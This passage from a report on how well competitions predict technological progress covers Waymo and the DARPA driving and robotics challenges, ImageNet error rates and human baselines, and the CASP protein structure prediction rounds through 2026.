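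Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The minimum fleet sizes listed in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars in ten of those cities. In one week that autumn, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo's cars drive around 50 million miles a quarter, which is only about one mile for every 16,000 that Americans drive.

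Once the service was growing, trend extrapolation was too optimistic, as the experts had been. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. At this rate, eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* projected a million a week by early 2026. Waymo was giving somewhat over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, as growth since April 2025 had slowed to one doubling in about 15 months.

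It has also been uneven. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and its California rides fell that summer. By September they had recovered to a record of roughly 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### Why winning did not bring quick deployment

The teams in the Urban Challenge knew beforehand what kinds of situation their cars would meet, because DARPA had listed them in the rules. There is no such list for public roads, where a car will sooner or later meet a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a mattress on the road or a child chasing a ball. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that a taxi fleet meets some of them every day. A team can't prepare for all of them one by one, and it may take millions of miles of driving even to find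 out what they are.

The reliability that a taxi needs is also far beyond anything a race can measure. Suppose that a vehicle fails at random, at a constant average rate of *r* failures per mile. Its chance of finishing a 132-mile course is then e^(−132*r*):

| True failure rate | Chance of finishing 132 miles |
|---|---|
| One per 132 miles | 37% |
| One per 1,000 miles | 88% |
| One per 10,000 miles | 98.7% |
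| One per million miles | 99.99% |

A vehicle that fails once in a thousand miles would be useless as a taxi, yet it would have an 87.6% chance of finishing the race, compared with 99.99% for one that fails once in a million miles. If a judge initially thinks a car is equally likely to have either failure rate, seeing it finish should raise the judge's probability of the better rate from 50% to only 0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.876), or about 53%.

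To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per million miles, a tester needs about three million miles without a failure, or about 22,700 runs of the 2005 course. At a rate of one per million, the chance of driving that far without a failure is e^(−3), or about 0.05. The 23 vehicles in the 2005 race covered about 1,100 miles in total, and 18 of them failed, which is one failure for every 62 miles.

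A million miles is a realistic standard. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 3.77 crashes with an injury per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles or so. Crashes with a serious injury are rarer, at one in nearly five million miles. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the same calculation would require nearly 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet reached that distance only in October 2026, and people have died in crashes that involved its cars, so even that total does not settle whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

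The evidence is now strong for the more common kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human rate. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that federal regulators require and outsiders can check. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures don't show how the cars would do elsewhere.

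Even these cars rely on people. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff helped Waymo's cars in California 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles, or about once every 206 miles. DARPA allowed no help of this kind. If the calls for help came at random, a Waymo taxi would have about a 53% chance of covering 132 miles without one. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because city streets are much harder than an empty desert. But it shows that a company can run a useful service without passing DARPA's test every time, as long as its cars stop safely and someone answers their calls for help.

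A careful car can't always avoid crashes that other road users cause. Waymo's smallest advantage over human drivers is in front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. It has 48% fewer injury crashes of this kind than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer at junctions. A likely reason is that software can stop a car from hitting others but can do less about a driver who hits it from behind.

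Companies also need permission, and they can lose it. Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Waymo did not get approval to expand across 18 California counties until August 2026.

After the races, a spinning laser sensor of the type that became standard cost $75,000, and Buntz puts current laser sensors in the low hundreds of dollars. Cheaper parts have not yet made the self-driving business profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, although some of that loss comes from other businesses. Waymo's cars carried no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove in California that quarter.

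Almost none of these obstacles could have affected a race's result, so anyone forecasting a date for driverless taxis had to estimate them separately. In 2007, a forecaster could have seen at least the reliability problem by comparing the 60-mile course with the much longer distance people typically drive between crashes.

### The Robotics Challenge as a second case

DARPA has since used prize contests in other fields, including cybersecurity, which a later section covers. The closest parallel to the vehicle races is the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015. DARPA started it after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when radiation kept workers out of places where a machine might have limited the damage. The agency wanted robots that could use tools and move through buildings made for people. Operators could guide the robots by radio, but DARPA deliberately made the connection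 slow and unreliable.

This time teams could earn partial credit. In the trials of December 2013, 16 teams attempted eight separate tasks, such as climbing a ladder, opening doors and clearing debris, with each task worth up to four points. The Japanese team SCHAFT won with 27 points out of 32. The teams did well enough that DARPA made the final harder.

In the June 2015 final, 23 teams each had an hour to do eight tasks in a row. Each robot had to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Three teams completed all eight. KAIST, a Korean university, was the fastest at just under 45 minutes and won $2 million. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it less likely to fall.

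Many of the others did fall, while walking over the rubble, getting out of the vehicle or just reaching for a door handle. Carnegie Mellon's was the only one that got up again without human help. The points alone would not have shown this, since a robot that fell could lose a few minutes and still score well. But the falls mattered more than the points for predicting when such robots would be useful, because a robot that needs people to lift it back onto its feet is no use in a building that people can't enter.

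The 2013 trials only partly predicted the results of the 2015 final. The teams that came second and third in the trials did so again in the final, but KAIST had finished outside the top eight in the trials, and SCHAFT had left the contest after Google bought it.

Nine years passed before a company paid to use a humanoid robot for regular work. In June 2024 the logistics company GXO agreed to pay for Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, to work in a warehouse in Georgia. For cars, almost 13 years passed between the Urban Challenge and the first driverless service open to the public. Two cases are too few for a rule, but they suggest that a small commercial service should be expected about a decade after a robot wins a contest like these, unless specific evidence points to faster progress. Even then, the first job may be much easier than the original goal. Digit carried plastic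 tubs across a flat floor, while DARPA had wanted a robot that could walk into a damaged nuclear plant.

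## A fixed test set in ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge scored every program on the same task each year, whereas DARPA's races mostly showed who had finished. From 2012, the test photographs also stayed the same. No other competition in this report has a cleaner progress curve, but earlier scores gave almost no sign of the biggest advance.

### One photograph, five guesses

Each test photograph has a single label, even if it contains several objects. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, gives the example of a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A program can't determine from the picture which object was labelled, so the organisers allowed five guesses. If a program guesses apple, fig, strawberry, lemon and bowl, its answer counts as correct because one guess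 matches the label. If it guesses pomegranate instead of strawberry, its answer counts as an error, even though the picture does contain an apple.

There were 100,000 test photographs, so a top-5 error rate of 6.66% means 6,660 misses. The organisers kept the labels on their own server.

The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and penalising entrants more for mistaking a dog for a ship than for mistaking one breed of dog for another. The entrants ranked in the same order on all three measures, so from 2012 the organisers used only the five-guess rule.

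### What the organisers hoped for

The organisers set no target score or date. They ran the first round, which had 1,000 categories, as a "taster competition" beside PASCAL VOC, an older contest with 20, according to ImageNet (2010). They wanted scale and many entrants. Li (2010) promised in the launch announcement, *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)*, to provide a ready-made basic program so that the "widest possible audience" could take part. More than 150 people or groups registered, but only 11 teams submitted results, according to slides from ImageNet.

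The organisers came closest to a forecast in 2014, when Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that people would soon need "significant effort, expertise, and time" to beat the best programs. The forecast was right but slightly cautious, since a program passed the human score they had reported about five months later. They also called their datasets "far from saturated", three years before they stopped running the challenge.

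### The winning errors, 2010 to 2017

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Best other team | Cut in error since last winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | 28.2% | 33.6% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 31.0% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% | 28% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | 7.3% | 43% |
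| 2015 | Microsoft Research (ResNet) | 3.57% | 3.58% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, a Chinese police research institute | 2.99% | 3.03% | 16% |
| 2017 | WMW, from Momenta and Oxford | 2.25% | 2.48% | 25% |

All of these entries used only the training photographs the organisers supplied. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' paper, and the rest from the official ImageNet results for 2015, 2016 and 2017. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) plot rounded versions of the same figures in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*. The error rate fell most in 2012, by 9.4 percentage points, but the winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining errors.

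AlexNet's result often appears as 15.3% instead of 16.4%. Both numbers are correct. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton competed as team SuperVision, and the results page of ImageNet (2012) lists two of their entries. One used only the supplied photographs and scored 16.4%. The other also used photographs from ImageNet's larger collection and scored 15.3%. The 16.4% figure is the right one for a trend line, because the other winners in the table had no extra data either. The two are easy to mix up. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, used 16.4% in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* and 15.3% in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

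### Why the competition gave no warning of AlexNet

Early in 2012 a forecaster had only two winning error rates, 28.2% from 2010 and 25.8% from 2011. Extending them in a straight line gives 23.4% for the next round, and assuming the same percentage improvement gives 23.6%. AI Impacts points out that the shape of the earlier trend is "entirely ambiguous". The two results also came from somewhat different tests, since the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011. They changed another 90 in 2012.

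Without AlexNet, progress would have appeared to stall in 2012. The second-best team that year had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, although the new categories may have made the task harder.

The leading teams of 2010 and 2011 had all followed much the same recipe. They described each photograph with features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and then trained a fairly simple program to connect those features with categories. AlexNet was a neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections, and it learned its own features from the raw pixels. Researchers had studied such networks widely in the 1980s, but none had come near the top in the first two rounds. The early results therefore measured how fast the older recipe was improving, which is very weak evidence about a different method. (Graphics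 processors, which a later section covers, had made such a large network practical to train.)

Someone who followed neural networks had better evidence, because in 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used one to beat people at recognising German traffic signs. That result was a reason to take the possibility of a large advance on ImageNet seriously, but the task had only 43 categories, so it was not a reason to expect one the next year.

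Once the other teams had switched to neural networks, trend extrapolation worked for a while. Continuing the yearly percentage improvement from 2012 to 2014 gives an error rate of 4.2% for 2015, and the winner achieved 3.57%. Continuing the 2012 to 2015 trend gives 1.3% for 2017, but the actual figure was 2.25%, partly because of problems with the test itself.

### One man's score as the human baseline

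The human baseline of 5.1% comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and one of the organisers. He described the experience in *What I learned competing against a convnet* (2014). He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, with 13 example pictures beside each category name. The labelling took about 25 hours, at about a minute per photograph. He got about 76 wrong, and GoogLeNet got 102 of the same photographs wrong.

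A second person practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%. In nearly half of those errors, that person had not noticed that the right category was on the list. The two people made different mistakes, and both were wrong on only five of the 204 photographs they both labelled. Counting a photograph as correct if either person got it right would give an error rate of 2.4%.

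People with no training do much worse. When AI Impacts had five people try the task, their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. Programs therefore passed the typical untrained person in 2012 and Karpathy in 2015. A forecast of when AI would reach "human level" on ImageNet could be three years off just because of who took the test.

Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft were the first to report a lower error than Karpathy's, at 4.94%, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015). The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead credits ResNet, which the same group entered later in 2015. In one sense this is reasonable, because Karpathy's error was measured on only 1,500 photographs, and chance alone means that his true error rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 6.2%. ResNet's 3.57% was clearly better than that, while 4.94% fell within the range.

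Karpathy, whom ResNet beat, made about 60% of his errors because he couldn't tell similar categories (mostly animals) apart or didn't realise that a category was available. The dataset has more than 120 breeds of dog, and few people know them all. GoogLeNet rarely had trouble with these, but it missed small or thin objects 22 times, while Karpathy never missed any for that reason. It also did poorly on photographs altered with colour filters. So the comparison tested knowledge of a long list of category names as much as eyesight. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general.

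A more thorough comparison found that programs caught up with people later. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people to label photographs and accepted every correct label for a photograph instead of just one. Only the newest programs of 2020 matched the best of the five, and people were still more accurate on everyday objects, excluding animals.

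### How a fixed test wears out

ImageNet came close to saturation within about three years of AlexNet. In 2012 the top two teams were almost ten percentage points apart. In 2015 the gap was 14 photographs out of 100,000, far too few to tell which program was better. The gap in 2017 was 230 photographs, so the test could still distinguish some entrants, but by then the labels seriously limited what it could measure.

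Russakovsky and colleagues had found 5 wrong labels among Karpathy's 1,500 photographs, and attributed another 24 of GoogLeNet's errors to pictures with several objects and no indication of which one mattered. Together these make up 1.9% of the photographs, compared with a winning error of 2.25% in 2017. Much of that remaining error probably came from wrong or ambiguous labels, and a better program could reduce that part only by learning to guess what the labellers would have chosen.

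Teams can also learn about a hidden test set from their scores. A team that sees its score after each submission can keep the changes that improved it, including those that helped only by luck. In 2015 a team from the Chinese company Baidu used about 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in six months, although the limit was two submissions a week, and the organisers banned it for a year. The test set was large, so the possible gain was small. If 200 unrelated programs all had a true error rate of 5%, the luckiest would have a measured error rate of about 4.8%. That difference is still enough to win a close round, or to appear to beat a human baseline of 5.1% a little sooner.

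The organisers added 5,500 new test photographs to the separate contest in locating objects in 2017, but left the classification photographs as they were. That July they passed the challenges to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, according to ImageNet (2017). Entries across all tasks had already fallen from 172 in 2016 to 115.

The classification test was therefore useful for forecasting for about three years, from 2012 to 2015. Before 2012, there were too few years of results, and they tracked a method that another was about to overtake. After 2015, the scores were too close to the limit set by the labels.

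### New photographs and new labels

After years of work on one set of test photographs, researchers suspected that programs had become good at those photographs rather than at recognising objects. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked this with a new test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The programs' first-guess accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

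Other results in the same study suggest that this drop did not come from researchers fitting their programs to the old test. The programs ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new photographs. Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new one, so the later programs, which had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test, lost the least. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to a subtle bias in how the new photographs were selected. They estimated that correcting for this bias reduced a drop of 11.7 points to 3.6.

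The new photographs were somewhat harder for programs but apparently not for people. The five people Shankar and colleagues tested did about equally well on both sets. For a forecaster, the ranking of the programs and the direction of progress were far more reliable than the scores, because 95% on the original test did not mean 95% on similar photographs.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected better labels for 50,000 of the old photographs, allowing more than one label per picture. Recent programs had improved much less when scored on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the late progress on ImageNet therefore came from better predicting the original labellers' habits.

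These studies are now old, and the race for the top score is over. In May 2026, the best result on the leaderboard Codesota's *ImageNet*, which counts only the first guess, was still 91%, from a Google model of May 2022. AI systems improved enormously in those four years, which suggests that the test can now measure little of their progress.

### Where image recognition stands now

Today's leading models answer open questions about pictures instead of choosing from 1,000 labels, but their answers can still change from one try to the next. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on four decades of satellite images, asked each model the same 226 questions three times. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, answered 193 (85%) correctly all three times and 206 (91%) correctly at least once.

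The six leading models were also less consistent on the mapping questions than on those whose answers they could compute from recorded data. They were right on some tries and wrong on others for 13.7% of the mapping questions and 4.6% of the computed ones. Requiring three right answers instead of one lowered their scores by 6.8 points on the mapping questions and 2.4 points on the computed ones.

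ImageNet counted an answer as correct if any one of five guesses was right, whereas a stricter rule requires every try to be right. The choice of rule matters a great deal near the top of a scale. A program that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. A forecasting question about whether any of the tested models would score 90% on the 226 satellite questions would have resolved yes if one right answer in three tries was enough, and no if all three had to be right.

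## A blind test renewed every two years in CASP

CASP sets new questions in every round, so teams can't adapt their programs to one set of questions, as they could in the ImageNet challenge. But difficulty varies between rounds, so higher scores can come from easier questions as well as better methods.

### How a round works

A protein is a chain of small units called residues, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. Laboratories can read the order of the residues cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years.

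Early in a CASP year, the organisers ask laboratories for structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon. For CASP16, the 2024 round, 56 research groups in 15 countries supplied 103 targets, according to slides by the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych. CASP's *Message Board* (2024) requires that the measurements stay out of public view until the organisers have collected the predictions.

The organisers release the sequences between May and July. In the first stage of CASP16, automatic programs had three days to return a model and teams that included people had 14. Meanwhile, the laboratories send in the measured structures, and the organisers usually have 40–50% of them by the time the laboratories have offered their targets. In 2024 they had only about 20% by then, and the last structure arrived on 15 September.

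The assessors then judge the models without knowing who made them. They can't enter the part of the contest they judge, and entrants aren't allowed to contact them directly. The assessors learn the teams' identities at a meeting in the autumn, and everybody else sees the results around the time of the closing conference.

The secrecy sometimes fails. In 2024 the organisers cancelled two targets because preprints about them had become public. Such a leak invalidates only one target, whereas a leaked answer key would have ruined ImageNet's whole test set.

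Entrants can't memorise the answers to new targets, but many new proteins have a relative whose structure is already known, which a program can use as a template. Targets with a close relative are easier than those with none, so the difficulty of each round depends on which proteins laboratories happen to be working on that year.

The organisers correct for this by comparing scores at similar levels of difficulty, which they estimate from how closely each target resembles known structures. The correction is imperfect because two proteins that resemble known structures equally closely can still differ in size or flexibility. The correction matters less for single proteins now that programs do well on most hard targets.

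### Measuring how close a model is

The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A computer lays the model over the measured structure and finds how far each residue is from its true position, using one carbon atom per residue. UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* describes the score as the percentage of these atoms within a threshold distance. In full, it is the average for four thresholds:

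GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues are about 3.8 ångströms apart.

Suppose that a protein has ten residues, and that the model misplaces them by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.6, 3.5, 5.1, 7.2 and 15 ångströms. Three are within 1 ångström, five within 2, seven within 4 and nine within 8. The score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60. (The real calculation looks for the best way to lay one structure over the other at each threshold separately.)

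Moving the last residue from 15 to 30 ångströms away would leave the score at 60, since it was already outside every threshold. The root-mean-square distance, another common measure, would rise from 5.7 to 10.0 ångströms. GDT_TS is therefore better for judging a model that is mostly right but has one misplaced end. However, it does not measure the positions of most atoms, including some that matter a great deal in drug design.

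Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist then at Harvard who had entered the contest, gave a rough guide to the scale in a December 2018 blog post. Random models score about 20, a model with the right general shape about 50, and an accurate version of that shape about 70. A model scores above 90 only when the small details are right too. It scores exactly 90, for example, if every residue is within 2 ångströms and 60% are within 1.

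### Scores from 1994 to 2024

| Rounds | Easy targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2002 | Rose as more structures became known and teams got better at finding relatives | Rose from near random to the right general shape for some small proteins |
| 2004–2014 | Almost flat | Almost flat; the best team's median was roughly 30 to 45 |
| 2016 | Improved more than in the previous ten years | Best models averaged 52.9 |
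| 2018 | Improved further | Best models averaged 65.7 |
| 2020 | Best models averaged about 92 | AlphaFold2's median was 87 |
| 2022 and 2024 | Median for all targets above 90: slightly up in 2022, then flat | Included in the figure for all targets |

The figures for hard targets in 2016 and 2018 use the best model that any team submitted for each target, while the 2020 figure comes from one team. This difference makes the rise in 2020 look slightly smaller than it was.

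The first AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, won in 2018. It produced highly accurate models for 24 of the 43 hardest protein parts, compared with 14 for the next best team. AlphaFold2, a new design, had a median score of 92.4 over all targets in 2020. According to The Decoder's *CASP15*, it predicted 70 of nearly 100 structures about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them.

### The plateau and what ended it

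For a hard target, a program had to search an enormous number of possible shapes. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. The leading programs of the early 2000s narrowed the search by assembling short fragments of known structures and estimating which combination had the lowest energy. This worked for some small proteins, but larger ones have far more combinations, and the energy estimates were too crude to pick out the right one.

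On easy targets, entrants could copy the template's shape, but they often made the model worse when they tried to correct the places where the target differed from the template. As more protein structures became known, entrants had better templates, but this problem remained.

Researchers got past this problem by using evidence from evolution. Two residues that are far apart along the chain can touch once it has folded. If a mutation changes one of them, the protein may work badly until a mutation in the other compensates, so the two positions tend to change together. A program can find such pairs by comparing thousands of related sequences, and infer from them which residues touch. Researchers call this contact prediction.

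Researchers had known since the 1990s that residues in contact tend to change together as a protein evolves, but two obstacles made it hard to predict contacts this way. The first was that residues can be linked indirectly. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they don't touch. Around 2011, several groups found statistical methods that separated direct links from indirect ones. The second obstacle was that these methods needed many related sequences, which cheap DNA sequencing was by then supplying.

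The effect reached CASP in 2014, when one team used contacts to build an accurate model of a hard protein with 256 residues, far larger than in any similar success before. Contact accuracy then roughly doubled in 2016, according to the organisers' overview of that round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*. The share of the best entrant's predicted contacts that were real rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Neural networks brought much of the later gain because they could learn typical patterns of contacts.

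AlphaFold extended this approach in 2018. It predicted how far apart each pair of residues was, which is more informative than whether they touch, and then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted those distances. AlphaFold2 removed the separate fitting step. A single network processed the related sequences and the geometry together and produced the atoms' positions.

Tobin Sosnick (2023) gives three reasons why the problem suited AI: it involved a massive search, more than 100,000 known structures were available for training, and success was easy to measure. All three were largely in place during the last years of the plateau, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict when it would end.

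Contact accuracy was a better guide to future progress. A forecaster who saw it rise by 20 percentage points between 2014 and 2016 could have expected 67% in 2018, close to the actual 70%. Two rounds are weak evidence of a trend, as ImageNet's first two showed. But forecasters also had a known reason to expect predicted structures to improve as contact accuracy rose, since a program that knows more of the contacts has far fewer shapes to search. The structure scores alone showed no sign of this improvement before 2016.

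### What people expected before 2018 and 2020

Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick, both successful entrants, argued in a 2005 paper that the structures already known were in principle enough to solve the problem for proteins that fold as a single compact unit. They thought the field needed a better way to find the right template. They were right that the main need was for better methods, though AlphaFold2 did not depend on finding a template. They gave no date, and a reader who took the paper to mean that success was near would have waited 15 years.

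In his 2018 post, AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold had brought about twice the usual progress for one round. He also projected that if the recent trend continued for two more rounds, or about four years, the problem could be called solved for general shape, with an average score of around 85.

The scores for hard targets support his arithmetic. They had risen by 12.8 points in one round, and repeating that rise would give 78.5 in 2020 and 91.3 in 2022. AlphaFold2 passed 85 in 2020, so his prediction was two years too late, a small error compared with those of most dated predictions in this report. A later section explains how to judge whether AlphaFold2 broke the trend.

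DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told *The Guardian* in December 2018 that the team had not solved the problem and that AlphaFold was a first step, but that the team had many ideas it had not yet tried. An outsider could have taken the untried ideas as a reason to expect another large gain, but companies often make such claims.

CASP's organisers seem to have expected slower progress. The summary of their grant application to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describes computed models as "still seldom competitive with experiment" and proposes ways to make them more accurate. It mentions the coronavirus, so the organisers probably wrote it in 2020, shortly before AlphaFold2's results. NIH renewed the grant in the 2021 financial year, and it ran until May 2025. The description was accurate when they wrote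 it, but a plan of that length suggests they expected the gap between models and experiment to last several years.

CASP co-founder John Moult later called the result "just astonishing" in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. Leading structural biologist Janet Thornton said in 2020 that she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. Such recollections are weaker evidence than forecasts, because people seldom recall having expected something that surprised everyone around them. But they agree with the grant summary and come from the people who knew the scores best.

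None of these statements includes a probability, so they can't receive a Brier score. They suggest that the curve was a better guide than the experts' general impression of it, since the only person here who extended the curve with numbers came closest.

### What "solved" left out

In December 2020 Moult said the problem was in some sense solved. AlQuraishi, by then at Columbia University, told *Nature* that the core problem had arguably been solved and that many researchers would probably leave the field. He wrote on his blog that he considered AlphaFold2 a solution to predicting the fixed shape of a single protein, but that reasonable people could disagree about what counts as a solution.

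A forecasting question about whether anyone would "solve protein structure prediction" by 2020 would therefore have been hard to resolve. The answer could be yes if "solve" meant a median GDT_TS above 90 on single proteins, and no if it meant the same accuracy on groups of proteins bound together. The next two rounds show how different these tasks were.

The test is close to saturation for single proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports a small improvement from 2020 to 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though AlphaFold3 came out shortly after CASP16 began. The paper attributes this to errors in the laboratory structures, which limit how closely a model can agree with them. In 2024 an assessor could use the models to suggest corrections to three of the laboratory structures.

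This limit is a better reference line than the human baseline for ImageNet because it depends on the precision of laboratory methods rather than on who took the test. It also helps explain the flat curve. If methods had simply stopped improving, we would not expect the models to show errors in the measurements.

Some single proteins are still hard to predict. Of the 54 proteins or parts of proteins in the 2024 assessment, 21 had no model scoring 90 or more, and 18 of those 21 came from proteins with at least 500 residues. Yuan, Cong and Grishin (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that entrants got the general shape right in every case but had trouble with details such as irregular stretches of the chain, and with proteins that change shape when they bind to others.

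Most proteins work in groups called complexes, and the large gain in predicting their structures came in 2022. The organisers score each model from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduces the contacts between the proteins, penalising both false and missed contacts. In 2024 the best models averaged about 0.8, a little higher than in 2022, but the assessors thought easier targets might explain part of the difference. Nobody has measured the experimental limit for this score, though it is probably higher than 0.8.

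In earlier rounds the organisers also told entrants how many copies of each protein a complex contained, which a biologist studying a new complex may not know. In 2024 they withheld these numbers until after the first stage. Many groups still got them right for about 70% of the targets, usually by looking at related complexes. A forecast of how useful the programs are outside the contest should use the results from that stage.

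Antibodies are much harder to predict. The immune system makes them within weeks to fit a particular intruder, so an antibody and its target lack the long history of residues changing together that made single proteins predictable. One team did well in 2024 by combining an older physics-based method with many runs of AlphaFold, but the scores were still poor for three of the eight targets.

Eight targets are also too few to measure progress. A method that works on half of all antibody complexes would have a 36% chance of succeeding on at least five of the eight. The same method could succeed on three in one round and five in the next purely by chance.

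RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into shapes. In 2024 neural networks did no better than traditional methods on the 42 RNA targets, and both did badly when no related structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that far fewer RNA structures than protein structures are available for training. RNA's chemistry may also make the problem inherently harder. The best team combined a neural network with a traditional method.

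Several published papers claimed good results on RNA from neural networks before CASP tested them. CASP notes that in a later contest on the website Kaggle, neural networks were again usually no better than the older approach. A forecaster who relied on the papers would have been far too optimistic. Researchers who test their own program choose the test, and they may not notice that some of the test's answers resemble structures in the training data. This is the strongest argument for using a blind test to track progress, even one with few targets.

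The organisers describe the 2024 results for both single proteins and RNA as a "performance plateau". Single-protein predictions have little room left to improve on this test, so we would learn nothing new from another flat round. RNA predictions have a great deal of room, and their scores could rise quickly if someone collected more data or found a method that needed less.

### The 2026 round

By June 2026, 269 groups had registered for CASP17, and the organisers had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets, according to CASP. The high share of RNA fits the organisers' decision to concentrate on what programs still do badly. It also means that the average score across all targets would probably fall even if every method had improved, so only comparisons within a category are useful.

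The first rankings came out in time for the closing conference in Rome. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua on 30 November, describes several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The team came first in predicting single proteins, the number of copies in a complex, and complexes that involve the immune system. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of the models they produce.

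The account comes from the supercomputer centre and gives ranks without scores. As with goals in RoboCup, a first place shows only that a team did better than the others, so it doesn't show whether antibody complexes have become predictable. Some successful teams in 2024 also generated many models and chose among them, so the ranking alone is not a reason to expect a jump like the one in 2020. A full comparison with earlier rounds may take a while, since the organisers' overview of CASP16 appeared about 11 months after that round's conference.

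Google DeepMind produced the largest gains of 2018 and 2020, and its methods were behind those of 2022, but it is no longer driving progress in the same way. In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company had split up the team because the team had largely done what it set out to do, and that researchers elsewhere were continuing the work. A forecaster should therefore be careful about assuming that the pace of those years will carry over to RNA or antibodies.

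### Keeping the series going

CASP is cheap to run. Its main NIH grant was worth $638,990 in both 2021 and 2024, or about $1.3 million for each two-year round. The laboratories provide the structures for free, and the teams pay for their own computing.

CASP still nearly ended in 2025. The grant expired on 31 May, and in August *Science* reported that the organisers had no renewal and would soon run out of money. Google DeepMind reportedly helped with a one-time gift, and CASP17 went ahead. But that gift does not guarantee a round in 2028, and it is awkward for the organisers to need money from a company whose programs they assess.

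A missed round would be hard to replace. Once laboratories publish their structures, newer programs can train on them, and nobody can be sure that an accurate prediction was made without seeing the answer. Researchers could still test saved copies of older programs if they knew when the training data ended, but they could not find out what human teams would have predicted that summer or how well the best unpublished methods would have done.

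The timing was also poor. A funder who looked only at the scores for single proteins in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that CASP had finished its work. In 2012, after almost a decade with little progress, a funder could have reached the same conclusion for the opposite reason. If the money had run out then, CASP would not have recorded the rise in contact accuracy, which was the best early sign of the progress that followed.

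## A rating scale shared with humans in computer Go

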